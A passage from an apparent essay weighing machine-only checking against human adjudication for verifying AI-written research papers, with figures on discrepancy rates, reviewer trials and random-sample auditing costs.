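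Machine-only checking works best in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of who or what wrote it. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, and Torres describes a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. Most empirical research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Even if a program confirms that a script prints 79%, no formal rule can establish that the 500 questions measure reasoning.

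A defender of machine-only checking could accept much of this and still argue that people should check the automated checkers instead of the papers. People would build the benchmarks, look for errors the checkers miss and decide which checks a paper needs, and the agents would then judge the papers. This is a reasonable plan for low-stakes research, where the alternative is no check at all. Its weakness is that people would have to update the benchmarks as the AI systems that write papers change, because a checker that performs well on one generation of AI-written papers may miss the mistakes typical of the next.

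### The case for human adjudication

Under the rival arrangement, agents check every paper and people decide what the findings mean. Experience at STAI-X supports this, since the agent did most of the searching and people corrected its misreadings of the code. The ICML challenge also supports it, since people withdrew a false accusation after noticing a unit error in the replication.

Adjudicating discrepancies takes far less time than replicating a study. AuditOwl reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper. If the Society's studies had produced as many, and a person needed ten minutes for each, two or three people could have kept up with all 936 studies. People would also consider the interpretation, where the agents were weakest, at least in the papers they looked at.

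Pennock (2026) also gives a moral reason in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Pennock argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, so the scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions from other researchers and the public. Someone must likewise answer for a verdict that accuses an author of an error.

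The main reply is that adjudicators see only what the agents flag, so a human signature may give a paper more credibility than it deserves. People may also stop looking for errors themselves. In the 2024 trial with ChatGPT, the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI.

That trial used much weaker models, so it is a poor guide to how people would work with current auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which reviewers examined an AI-written report that contained deliberately corrupted claims. All the reviewers had the report and the code, and half could also question an audit agent. With only eight reviewers, the experiment could detect only a very large difference between the two groups.

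An organiser can limit the damage from missed errors by having people fully check a random sample of the papers that the agents passed. If they check 59 and find no errors, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed papers are wrong, apart from errors that people miss too. At 13 working days per paper, the sample would occupy about 13 people for twelve weeks, compared with 200 people to check everything and two or three to handle only the agents' flags. The organiser would have to repeat the check whenever a new model changed either the papers or the checker.
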